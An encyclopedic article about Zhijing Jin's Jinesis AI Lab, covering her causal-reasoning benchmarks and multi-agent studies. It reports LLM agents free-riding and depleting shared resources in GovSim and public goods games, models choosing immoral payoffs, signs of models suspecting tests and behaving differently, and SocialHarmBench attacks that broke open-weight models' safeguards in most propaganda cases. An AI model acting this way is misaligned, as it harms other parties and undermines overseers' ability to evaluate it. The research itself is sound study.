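# The Jinesis AI Lab: how Zhijing Jin's research group grew from Tübingen and Zürich to Toronto

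## The doctorate in Tübingen and Zürich

The computer scientist Zhijing Jin leads the Jinesis AI Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Its members study how AI language systems reason about cause and effect, and what can go wrong when several AI agents interact. The work on cause and effect began during Jin's doctorate, which she split between a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, Germany, and ETH Zürich, a technical university in Switzerland.

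Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from text to predict and produce language. They belong to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds computational models of language. Causal inference is a set of methods for working out whether one thing causes another or the two merely occur together. For example, people in hospital die at a higher rate than people at home, but this doesn't show that hospitals cause deaths, because illness both brings people there and kills them. The text LLMs learn from is full of such correlations. In *Zhijing Jin on LLMs, Causality, and Multi-Agent Systems*, the interviewer Filan (2024) asked whether LLMs understand the causal structure of the world or only pick up correlations, and Jin spent much of her doctorate testing that.

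The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) has sites in Tübingen and Stuttgart. Its machine learning research is based in Tübingen, where Bernhard Schölkopf directs the Empirical Inference Department. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of AI researchers that began in 2018. Each student in its doctoral programme has supervisors at two institutions.

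### Supervisors in two countries

Schölkopf was Jin's primary advisor, and Mrinmaya Sachan of ETH Zürich was her secondary advisor. In the 2025 ELLIS interview *Beyond the Thesis with Zhijing Jin*, Jin says that she and Schölkopf explored how causal reasoning could strengthen language systems, while Sachan guided the NLP side. She met Sachan through ELLIS, and says she could not have built a research agenda between causal reasoning and NLP without both of them. She also credits Schölkopf and the institute with trusting her to choose her own direction before it was widely recognized.

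A doctorate on ELLIS's academic track must involve two institutions in different European countries and a stay of at least six months with the co-advisor, according to ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process*. Jin's plan met that minimum. ELLIS's project description, *Zhijing Jin*, lists a doctorate from January 2021 to December 2023, with an exchange from January to June 2023. The project aimed to make NLP models more robust with ideas from causal inference, and to apply NLP and causal inference together to social questions, such as how policies, public opinion and the media affect one another.

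In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, made Jin one of its technical PhD fellows. The fellowship is an early tie to AI safety. The institute's biography, *Zhijing Jin*, gives a different account of her doctoral research, presenting it as work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. It puts causal methods that make models more robust and easier to explain under "inner alignment", which usually means that a system has really learned the goal its makers set. It puts work on fitting models to human values under "outer alignment", the choice of the right goal. The "inner alignment" label fits loosely, since robustness and explainability cover much more than whether a system has learned its goal.

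The institute also lists Rada Mihalcea of the University of Michigan and Ryan Cotterell of ETH Zürich as co-supervisors, while ELLIS lists only Schölkopf and Sachan. Jin credits all four in the thesis acknowledgements, along with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

### Which university awarded the degree

The University of Tübingen formally awarded Jin's PhD in computer science, although according to the University of Toronto's *New faculty spotlight* and another of its announcements, Jin received it from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) and ETH Zürich in 2024. Tübingen's library holds *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2024) as a computer science dissertation, with Schölkopf as reviewer, an oral examination on 13 December 2024 and publication five days later. Jin also received an honourable mention for the Wilhelm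 Schickard Dissertation Award, a prize for dissertations in Tübingen's computer science department, according to MPI-IS's *Zhijing Jin receives honorable mention for the Wilhelm Schickard Dissertation Award*.

The two descriptions come from how German research institutes and European networks train doctoral students. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Doctoral programs*, the Max Planck Society does not award doctorates; its students do their research at an institute and get their degree from a partner university. ELLIS cannot award degrees either. It describes its programme as a layer on top of existing graduate schools and leaves the degree to the student's home institution, typically the main supervisor's university. For the Max Planck campus in Tübingen, the degree-granting university is the University of Tübingen.

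The confusion is understandable because MPI-IS and ETH Zürich also run a joint programme, the Center for Learning Systems, whose fellows have a supervisor at each institution and do receive ETH degrees. Jin came through ELLIS instead. Toronto's wording is accurate about where she did the research and who supervised it. MPI-IS used similar shorthand in 2024, when it called her an ELLIS PhD student of its own department and ETH Zürich.

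### What the thesis covers

Jin posted the thesis for general readers the next year as Jin (2025), *Causality for Natural Language Processing*. It has four parts. Jin first tests how well LLMs carry out causal inference, then looks inside the models for the mechanisms behind their performance. In the third part, on causal and anticausal learning, Jin examines whether it matters for an NLP task if the text is the cause or the effect of the label a model must predict. The last part applies causal reasoning to text-based social science, with studies of political decision-making and of how citations reflect scientific impact.

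The later parts of the thesis are what one would expect from the plan for ELLIS, but the opening chapters examine LLMs as causal reasoners, which the plan did not mention. Those chapters include two benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, used to compare models. Other researchers have used these benchmarks more than anything else in the thesis.

### Corr2Cause

Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell what follows, causally, from a list of correlations. It has more than 200,000 items. Each gives a premise, stating which variables correlate and which are independent, and a hypothesis about two of them: for instance, that one directly causes the other, or that they share a common cause. The variables have letters for names, so a model cannot fall back on what it has read about smoking or vaccines. A small item of this kind runs as follows:

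> *Premise:* A closed system has three variables, A, B and C. A correlates with C. B correlates with C. A is independent of B.
>
> *Hypothesis:* A directly causes C.

To solve it, draw an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A and B are independent, so no arrow joins them. A correlates with C, and since A has no connection to B, only a direct link can account for that; the same holds for B and C. Each of these two links can point either way, which leaves four possible graphs:

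- A → C → B
- A ← C ← B
- A ← C → B
- A → C ← B

The two chains and the fork would all make A and B correlate by way of C. Only A → C ← B keeps them independent, just as two dice are independent although each correlates with their sum. The hypothesis is therefore valid. (The argument assumes that causes do not run in circles and that no two effects happen to cancel out exactly.)

If A and B instead correlate but become independent once C is held fixed, three of the same four graphs remain possible, namely the two chains and the fork. Statisticians call such a set a Markov equivalence class, and observational data cannot distinguish the graphs in it, however much is collected. A causes C in only one of the three. Corr2Cause counts a hypothesis as valid only if it holds in every graph of the class, so the correct answer changes to "no", although the premise is worded almost the same.

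Jin and her co-authors tried 17 language models in 2023, and all came out near chance. Only about 15% of the hypotheses are valid, so a model could reach high accuracy by always answering "no". Researchers therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of valid hypotheses it finds). Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, set several of the early scores beside their own results for two reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer:

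| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 | 15.1 | 31.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 27.4 | 15.9 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4 | 29.1 | 20.9 | 47.7 |
| BART MNLI | 33.4 | 31.6 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 | 53.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 | 70.2 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 79.8 | 73.4 | 87.7 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 83.8 | 90.9 | 77.8 |

Alpaca answered "yes" to nearly everything, and GPT-4 did hardly better. After fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, a version of the language model RoBERTa scored 94.7. But the fine-tuned models had learned the wording of the questions, and their scores fell when Jin and her co-authors changed it. RoBERTa dropped to 55.5 on paraphrased test items, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when only the variable names changed.

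Models in 2025 scored much higher than this, but the comparison with GPT-4 is not quite fair, because Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar wrote the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method, into the prompt. In the four-prompt version, each prompt covers one step: find which variables are directly linked, find where two arrows meet, orient the remaining links where possible, and judge the hypothesis. The results show that a reasoning model can carry out the procedure fairly reliably on small graphs, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would think of the procedure unprompted.

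There is little evidence on newer models. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, still use GPT-4's 29.1 as their figure for an untrained model. Their main contribution is a proof that certain kinds of training cannot separate causal graphs whose descriptions look almost alike. If two inputs have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, the model's scores for them can differ by at most *Bκ*√(2δ), where *B* and *κ* are fixed limits on the model. As graphs grow, δ approaches zero, and so does the difference between the scores. The proof assumes that training hardly changes the model's internal features. Its motivating example is mistaken because it treats a chain and a fork as nearly identical inputs that need opposite answers. The two belong to the same equivalence class, so Corr2Cause gives them the same premise and the same answer. Every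 correct answer in their extended test, which has up to 24 variables, is "no", so a program that always said "no" would get full marks.

### CLadder

CLadder, also from 2023, supplies numbers and requires a calculation. Jin and her co-authors generated its 10,000 questions with a program that picks a causal graph, assigns probabilities, works out the answer and presents the problem as a short story with a yes-or-no question. The questions cover what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the three rungs of causation: association (what we should expect given what we observe), intervention (what would happen if we acted) and counterfactuals (what would have happened had things gone differently).

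A made-up example shows why association and intervention can come apart. Half the patients with some disease have a mild case and half a severe one. Of the mild cases, 90% recover with a drug and 80% without it; of the severe cases, 50% recover with it and 40% without. Doctors give the drug to 80% of severe cases but only 20% of mild ones. Among those who took the drug, 58% recover, against 72% of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful. To find its real effect we have to weight each group by its share of all patients:

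P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

The "do" marks an intervention: everyone gets the drug, or nobody does. The drug raises recovery by ten percentage points.

Early models scored only slightly above chance on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%, but doubt that causal reasoning explains the scores. CLadder's generator leaves patterns in its questions. Many questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no grasp of language, averaged 87% after training on surface features of the text. The data have been public since 2023, so many LLMs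 may well have picked up the same patterns in training, although nobody outside the companies can check this for closed models.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. Five leading models lost at most 4.2 percentage points without the description of the causal graph and the background conditions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a good reasoner might guess a small graph from the story. But the models also scored 11 to 21 points above chance without probabilities that the calculation needs, which is harder to explain as good reasoning. On CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about chance. The random forest scored 79.1% there, so CounterBench probably has surface patterns of its own and may not be a clean test either, but a high score on CLadder is no longer good evidence of causal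 reasoning.

Jin's own group has found the opposite error, in which correct answers are marked wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the European computational linguistics conference EACL whose authors include Jin and Sachan, examines the formulas that models write on the way to an answer. A grader that compares text will reject a correct formula if it differs from the one in the answer key. In the drug example, P(recovery | do(drug), severity) and P(recovery | drug, severity) are equal because severity is the only thing that affects both treatment and recovery. The group's program, DoVerifier, starts from the model's formula and applies the rules of probability and of Pearl's do-calculus, which govern when one may add, drop or replace an intervention. It counts the answer as correct if some sequence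 of steps leads to the reference formula.

On CLadder, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 58% to 94% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 57% to 73%. Two instruction-tuned models gained only two to four points because they already wrote formulas in the expected form. All four models are small and old by current standards, and He and colleagues acknowledge that some leading models already score close to the maximum on CLadder. Their result is compatible with that of Clarke and colleagues, who graded yes-or-no answers, which a model can get right without a valid formula.

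### The prize and the co-authors

ELLIS gave Jin one of its two PhD awards for 2025, and Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (2025) announced the prize on 2 December. In its list of award recipients, ELLIS praises the thesis for causal frameworks that reveal how language models reason. It also mentions cooperation in societies of LLMs. Jin had studied that subject in GovSim, a simulated fishing community, but it is not among the four parts of the thesis.

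The CLadder paper, as He and colleagues cite it, has eight authors besides Jin, Schölkopf and Sachan, so Jin was working with a sizeable team before she had a professorship or a lab. She has continued to work with her supervisors since the doctorate. Sachan co-wrote the DoVerifier paper, and the ACL Anthology's publication list, *Zhijing Jin*, lists Schölkopf and Mihalcea as her co-authors on a 2026 conference paper.

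## The fishing simulation and the turn to groups of AI agents

Jin had worked on moral reasoning before she turned to groups of AI agents. In 2022 she, the cognitive scientist Sydney Levine and others published a paper on how well language models match people's judgments about when to make exceptions to a rule. Max Kleiman-Weiner, who has studied moral judgment with Levine, was later a joint lead author of the GovSim study with Jin and Giorgio Piatti.

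In the November 2024 interview with Filan, Jin explained how moral judgment fits with the work on causality. She said an agent must take two steps to act safely. It must first use causal inference to work out what will happen if it does A and what will happen if it does B, a step that Corr2Cause tests only in part. It must then judge what each outcome would mean for other people and for society, and choose the better one.

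Jin also said she had been impressed by "generative agents", a project in which researchers had LLMs play the residents of a digital village. Most tests of LLMs assume a single agent, but Jin saw in the project a way to study how several agents collaborate or cheat one another. She hoped such simulated societies could also be used to test policies.

### GovSim

GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, simulates a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents, all running on the same LLM, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch. The program carries out the five catches at once and makes them public. The agents then hold a town meeting, where they can propose rules or complain about an agent that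 takes too much, and afterwards each reflects on the month and plans the next. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

Under the doubling rule, the agents can safely take up to half the stock each month. If the lake holds *h* tons and they catch *x*, next month's stock is 2(*h* − *x*), which is at least *h* when *x* is at most *h*/2. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month from a full lake. The remaining 50 tons double to 100, and each agent has 120 tons after a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, nothing remains to double, and each ends the year with 20.

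Milder overfishing empties the lake only a little more slowly. If each agent catches 12 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and in the third month the agents try to catch 60 tons from a lake that holds 40.

Piatti and colleagues also told the same story about shepherds on a pasture and about factories on a river, with identical arithmetic. They ran each version five times per model:

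| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average gain per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 (40.0%) | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | none | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

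Four of the eight models at the bottom gained exactly 20 units per agent, which means they used up the whole resource in the first month. Even with GPT-4o, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3% when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four established agents.

### What kept the fish alive

The agents managed the resource better when they could talk, and they mostly used their meetings to agree on catch limits. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion stage for the four best models, the agents overused the resource by 22% more.

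Piatti and colleagues got a larger gain by adding one sentence. It told each agent that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, and it gave the correct amount. On average, communities then lasted four months longer and each agent gained 29 more units. The researchers call this universalization, after the moral test "What if everybody does that?" Levine and Kleiman-Weiner had earlier studied how people use that test to judge one another.

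The sentence raises a moral question, but it also gives the agents a calculated number. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, separated the moral question from the number and found that most of the improvement came from the number. Explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical prompts. In terms of Jin's two steps, the agents had mainly lacked knowledge of the consequences.

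Piatti and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis by giving the models short problems about the simulation and comparing the scores with survival times. The ability to pick a sustainable catch when acting alone accounted for 92% of the variation in survival between models (*R*² = 0.92), although no model picked one more than 30% of the time. This is a correlation across a small set of models, and the stronger ones are better at most things, so it doesn't prove that poor foresight caused the collapses. The experiment with the added number is better evidence that it did.

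### The reproductions

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated the fishing simulation with three runs per model in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). Every model tested in both studies passed or failed as before. DeepSeek-V3, a newer model with open weights, sustained the lake's fish stock almost perfectly.

Curvo and colleagues also changed the story to one in which the agents share a house where trash piles up, and removing it takes time and effort. The mathematical structure is the same as in the fishery, yet five of the eight models that had emptied the lake within about two months kept the house habitable for the full year in every run. The agents discussed taking turns only in the house. The researchers suggest that the agents may be averse to losses, or that the models learned to share out chores from their training text. A model's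 result in one game may not carry over to another, even when the mathematics is the same.

The outcome in mixed groups depended on how many careless agents they contained. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month but accepted a limit when the others proposed one, and the lake survived. With two such agents, one run in three lasted the year. With three, the lake was empty after the first harvest, before any agent had spoken.

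The original claim that only the largest models can sustain the resource is out of date. Silverio and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, could do it. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (2025), van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues reproduced the effect of size among the original models, but found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

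### Reasoning models that free-ride

Jin's next study of cooperation pointed the other way. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot instead of taking from one. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, regardless of who paid in. An agent that contributes *c* tokens to a pot of *C* therefore earns

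(20 − *c*) + 1.6*C*/7.

A contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the giver. If all seven agents give everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If one gives nothing while the other six give everything, the free-rider ends with 47.4 and the others with 27.4. If nobody gives, each keeps 20.

Before contributing, each agent also chooses between two groups, each with its own pot. (The sums above assume that all seven choose the same one.) One has no sanctions. In the other, members receive 20 extra tokens, which they can spend on rewarding or punishing one another: a token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment costs the target three. The agents cannot talk. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding:

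| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every LLM did the opposite.

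The title goes further than these figures support. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the study ran o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini only once each. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode but settled on a fixed, middling contribution. The result is strongest for o1-mini, which often justified giving nothing as the way to maximise its own payoff.

The conflict with van Erven and colleagues' findings probably comes from differences between the games. In GovSim, even a selfish agent has a reason to spare some fish, because an empty lake yields nothing for the rest of the year. Better planning therefore helps everyone. In the public goods game, an agent that calculates its own payoff for the round will find that it earns the most by contributing nothing. Reasoning can supply the knowledge in Jin's first step, but whether that helps the group depends on what the agent is trying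 to achieve.

Jin has nevertheless put the finding in general terms. In the abstract of her 2026 talk in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series* at Toronto, she wrote that stronger reasoning often makes models more prone to free-riding.

### Adding a moral choice

MoralSim tests the judging step more directly. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) adapted the GovSim code to two-player games in which the profitable choice is morally wrong. In one story, two companies train rival LLMs and can violate their users' privacy to gain an advantage. In a month with 100 new users, each company would get 50 if both respected privacy. If only one violated it, that company would get 75 and its rival 25, but if both did, the scandal would cut the total to 60, or 30 each.

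All nine models cooperated more in these stories than in neutral versions of the games, but the share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Backmann and colleagues conclude that no model consistently behaves morally. Their standard is demanding, because the opponent always defects in half of the main experiments and a perfect score requires an agent to keep cooperating anyway.

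### GT-HarmBench

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, covers a wide range of single decisions instead of repeated play. It started from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involve several parties whose choices affect one another, matched them to six classic games and wrote a scenario for each match. The model then graded its own scenarios for realism and structure, and 1,535 of 1,816 passed.

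In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. In the main results both players are copies of the same model, and an outcome counts as socially optimal if it gives the two players the highest combined payoff:

| Game | The problem for the players | Socially optimal |
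|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match, but prefer different options | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation pays best, but is risky alone | 57% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 77% |
| Coordination | Both need to pick the same option | 80% |
| No Conflict | The best choice for each is best for both | 100% |

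Across all scenarios, the 15 models reached the best outcome 61% of the time. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 2,009 scenarios, the figure was 62%, and that number still appears on the University of Toronto's *Multi-Agent AI Safety* page. Results differed widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best outcome 87% of the time and Qwen3 30B 33%. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 72%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 63%. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between capability and social welfare, which counts against the idea that smarter models are simply more selfish.

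They also tested remedies by adding text to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points, though part of that gain may simply come from models following advice. Binding contracts added only three points on average, and in Chicken they raised crashes from 6% to 38%, as models often drove straight on once it was clear that the other side would swerve.

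### From games to deployed agents

The researchers make modest claims about what such games predict. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that real shared resources are far more complicated than their simulated lake, and present GovSim as a foundation for richer simulations, including some with human players. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against reading intent or moral reasoning into behaviour that a prompt produced, but they think their results are enough to reject the assumption that better reasoning alone improves cooperation.

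Cobben and colleagues have the most direct evidence on the question, because they varied how much the scenarios looked like games. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories lowered the share of socially optimal outcomes by 10.6 points on average. Given only the payoffs, models in the Prisoner's Dilemma chose the selfish equilibrium about 91% of the time. Abstract games may therefore make LLMs look more selfish than they would be in a realistic setting.

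Even when a story is realistic, models may suspect a test and behave differently. Cobben and colleagues had another LLM search the written reasoning of ten models for signs of such suspicion, and it found them in 0.34% of cases. This is reassuring only to the extent that the models write down what affects their choices. Deployed agents will also interact with different models. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of good outcomes fell by six percentage points, and the most cooperative models suffered most of the losses.

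Jin has since studied more elaborate societies of agents. In April 2026, she completed a study with Ryan Faulkner, Joel Leibo and others on cooperation under elected leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which cites that study, uses a GovSim commons to examine how agents govern themselves.

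## The Toronto appointment and the founding of the lab

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced Jin's appointment in *Zhijing Jin will become Assistant Professor at the University of Toronto* (2024), published on 15 July 2024, five months before her doctoral oral examination. According to the notice, she would start in 2025 and would also hold a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and be a faculty member at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto.

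Jin says that Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's LLMs, encouraged her to apply. She does not say that he took any part in the hiring. In her thesis acknowledgements, she describes meeting him as a big moment at the end of her PhD. She also recalls conversations with him and others from 2024, when she gave several talk tours.

### What each affiliation provides

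Jin's professorship is in the Department of Computer Science, and CIFAR's profile of Jin lists electrical and computer engineering as a second department. The University of Toronto's *Department of Computer Science welcomes its newest faculty members in 2024–2025* introduces Jin as one of four new faculty members. Another of the four, the privacy researcher Anwar Hithnawi, also came from ETH Zürich. The lab has doctoral students enrolled at the university.

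Research on LLMs uses a lot of computing power. According to the Vector Institute's *Faculty Members*, its 57 faculty members get priority access to high-performance computers, desk space in Toronto, help from Vector's engineers, and programmes for finding interns and postdoctoral researchers. Most hold their membership in addition to a university professorship.

CIFAR, a research organisation that runs the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs under Canada's national AI strategy, announced Jin's chair on 2 October 2025. Each chair brings five years of dedicated funding, according to Brooks (2025) in *Advancing AI research in Canada*. Liam Paull, a robotics researcher in Montreal whose chair CIFAR renewed at the same time, told Brooks that the funds are unrestricted. Other holders described spending them on a postdoc, international students and risky projects that are harder to fund elsewhere.

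CIFAR wants the programme to bring leading researchers to Canada and keep those already working there. By May 2026 it supported 143 chairs, according to CIFAR (2026). Every holder belongs to one of three national institutes: Vector, Mila in Montreal or Amii in Edmonton, so Jin's chair is tied to her Vector membership. The chair was probably part of the offer that brought her to Toronto, since it appeared in the Max Planck notice more than 14 months before CIFAR's announcement.

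Jin is a faculty affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, the University of Toronto's centre for research on how technology affects society. The affiliation is a looser tie than a professorship, but it connects her with scholars outside computer science. In 2026 she gave a talk on free-riding among reasoning models in the institute's seminar series. She also belongs to the Acceleration Consortium, a Toronto group that combines AI with automated laboratories to speed up the discovery of materials, though it does not list her with any of its laboratories.

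### When the lab began

In a newsletter from early 2026, the Jinesis AI Lab says it was formally established at the University of Toronto in December 2024, but Jin's homepage lists it as "Founded in 2025".

Jin finished her doctorate in December 2024, so the earlier date may mark when an existing circle of students became a named group. In her thesis, she thanks 46 people she had advised, five of whom later appear as lab members on her homepage. The year 2025 fits the planned start of her professorship.

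The department announced that Jin would join on 1 July 2025. Seven weeks after that date, she was in Tübingen recording *The Causal Gap*, an episode of the Causal Bandits Podcast. The episode notes describe her as an incoming assistant professor preparing to open her lab. She was in Toronto at least briefly in September, when she and some of her students took a group photograph there.

Months afterwards, in March 2026, Jin's homepage still described her as an incoming assistant professor and a Max Planck research scientist, based in Europe. Someone had edited that paragraph since January to add EuroSafeAI, the Swiss nonprofit through which the lab's European team works, but had left "incoming" in place. The word may still simply have been out of date, since the page's heading called her an assistant professor without qualification. Her staff profile at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent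 Systems had the same wording as the paragraph in April.

CIFAR listed Jin as an assistant professor, without "incoming", in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute did the same in September. These listings are only weak evidence that she had started the job, because her own homepage heading had also left out "incoming" before she started.

The Acceleration Consortium's profile from August 2026 is slightly better evidence. It is almost identical to the biography in the Jinesis AI Lab's *Press Room*, where Jin is an "incoming" professor and a "postdoctoral" scientist at Max Planck, but it has neither of those words. Somebody probably updated it, although an editor may simply have shortened it. In the profile, Jin still has a second job as a research scientist at Max Planck.

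The University of Toronto's *Summer 2026 Timetable*, which also covers the following academic year, lists no graduate computer science course for Jin in autumn 2026 or winter 2027. Hithnawi and Aviad Levis, who were part of the same group of new faculty, each have one in the autumn. This is inconclusive, because the timetable leaves out purely undergraduate courses and universities often give new professors a lighter teaching load at first.

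No public source gives the date Jin took up the post. The wording of the profiles suggests that she started between the spring and late summer of 2026 and kept her Max Planck position. She may also have formally started earlier while working mainly from Europe, which would fit most of the same evidence. As of late 2026, it is unclear how she divides her time between Toronto and Europe.

### The name

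"Jinesis" combines Jin's surname with "Genesis" and sounds like "Genesis". In January 2026, the only explanation on Jin's homepage was that the name honours the memory of Patrick Winston. By March, Jin had added a second explanation, that the rise of AI is bringing humanity into a new era.

Winston taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for almost 50 years and directed its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1972 to 1997. He died in July 2019. According to MIT News' *Professor Patrick Winston, former director of MIT’s Artificial Intelligence Laboratory*, he led the Genesis Group, which built systems meant to understand stories. Winston believed that this ability is one of the defining features of human intelligence. His Genesis program took in short, simple texts, including a version of *Macbeth*, and produced an interpretation of the connections between events.

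The name suits a lab that studies whether language models understand why things happen. But Winston tried to build a model of human understanding, while Jin mostly tests systems that others have trained on large amounts of text. Jin spent visiting semesters at MIT as an undergraduate and learned to do research there from Di Jin, a doctoral student in the group of Winston's colleague Peter Szolovits. She does not say on her homepage whether she knew Winston, and she does not thank him in the thesis.

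### What the lab is for

The motto on Jin's homepage is "Harness the power of AI to make the world a better place." The research summary on the same page covers three main subjects: causal reasoning in LLMs, groups of LLM agents, and "LLM Democracy Defense". Two supporting subjects are interpretability, which examines what happens inside a model, and robustness against attempts to manipulate one. Jin says the work contributes to AI safety and AI for science.

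In an interview on the University of Toronto computer science department's website, Jin begins with her love of languages and calls causal reasoning a foundation for more ethical AI. She wants to develop responsible AI that knows the consequences of its actions, the first of two steps toward safe agents that she set out in 2024. She says she is passionate about AI safety but does not mention groups of agents or catastrophic risk. The interview introduces her to students as a new member of the department, and she hopes that those who work with her will fall in love with languages too.

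Jin put scientific discovery first when she described her work to Brooks for CIFAR. She said a key project was the Causal AI Scientist, an LLM agent meant to analyse data and test hypotheses much as a human scientist would. During her term she wants to extend it across the natural and social sciences and establish Canada as a leader in causal AI. Both aims clearly suit a national programme that exists to attract researchers. Later in her answer, she presented the simulations of interacting agents as a way to understand AI behaviour and inform safety measures.

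On the website for its third subject, the Jinesis AI Lab describes its mission as investigating how AI interacts with democracy, by measuring bias and safety in models, mapping influence operations and building transparent benchmarks. The intended users are online platforms, journalists and policymakers. The description omits causal reasoning and groups of agents. The front page of the same site, *Democracy Defense*, more accurately presents the subject as one research line within the lab.

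The main example on that page is SocialHarmBench, a benchmark by Punya Syon Pandey, Jin and others. Its 585 prompts cover seven domains and 34 countries, and ask models to help with harms such as surveillance, propaganda and disinformation. When the researchers attacked the safeguards of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they succeeded 97% to 98% of the time in some of the worst categories, such as propaganda, political manipulation and the rewriting of history. The test shows that the safeguards are weak, but it does not measure how often anyone uses such models against a democracy, or whether such attempts succeed.

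The other paper on the page, *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, looks for political bias in LLMs. Both papers fit the aim of measuring bias and safety, but neither maps influence operations. The Jinesis AI Lab also says it works with newsrooms and civil-society organisations, but the only partner on the front page is the University of Michigan, where Jin's co-supervisor Mihalcea works. The mission is therefore broader than the work shown there. Jin's interest in politics does predate the lab. The thesis includes a study of how public opinion on social media affected US states' COVID-19 policies, and Jin gave a keynote called "LLMs and Democracy Defense" at a conference workshop in 2024.

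Jin warns most strongly about the dangers of AI in her statement for the Future of Life Institute, which asked why she cares about "AI existential safety", the prevention of disasters that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. She answers that AI is rapidly entering every part of society, and warns of "potentially catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI misalignment", where "superintelligent" means far more capable than people.

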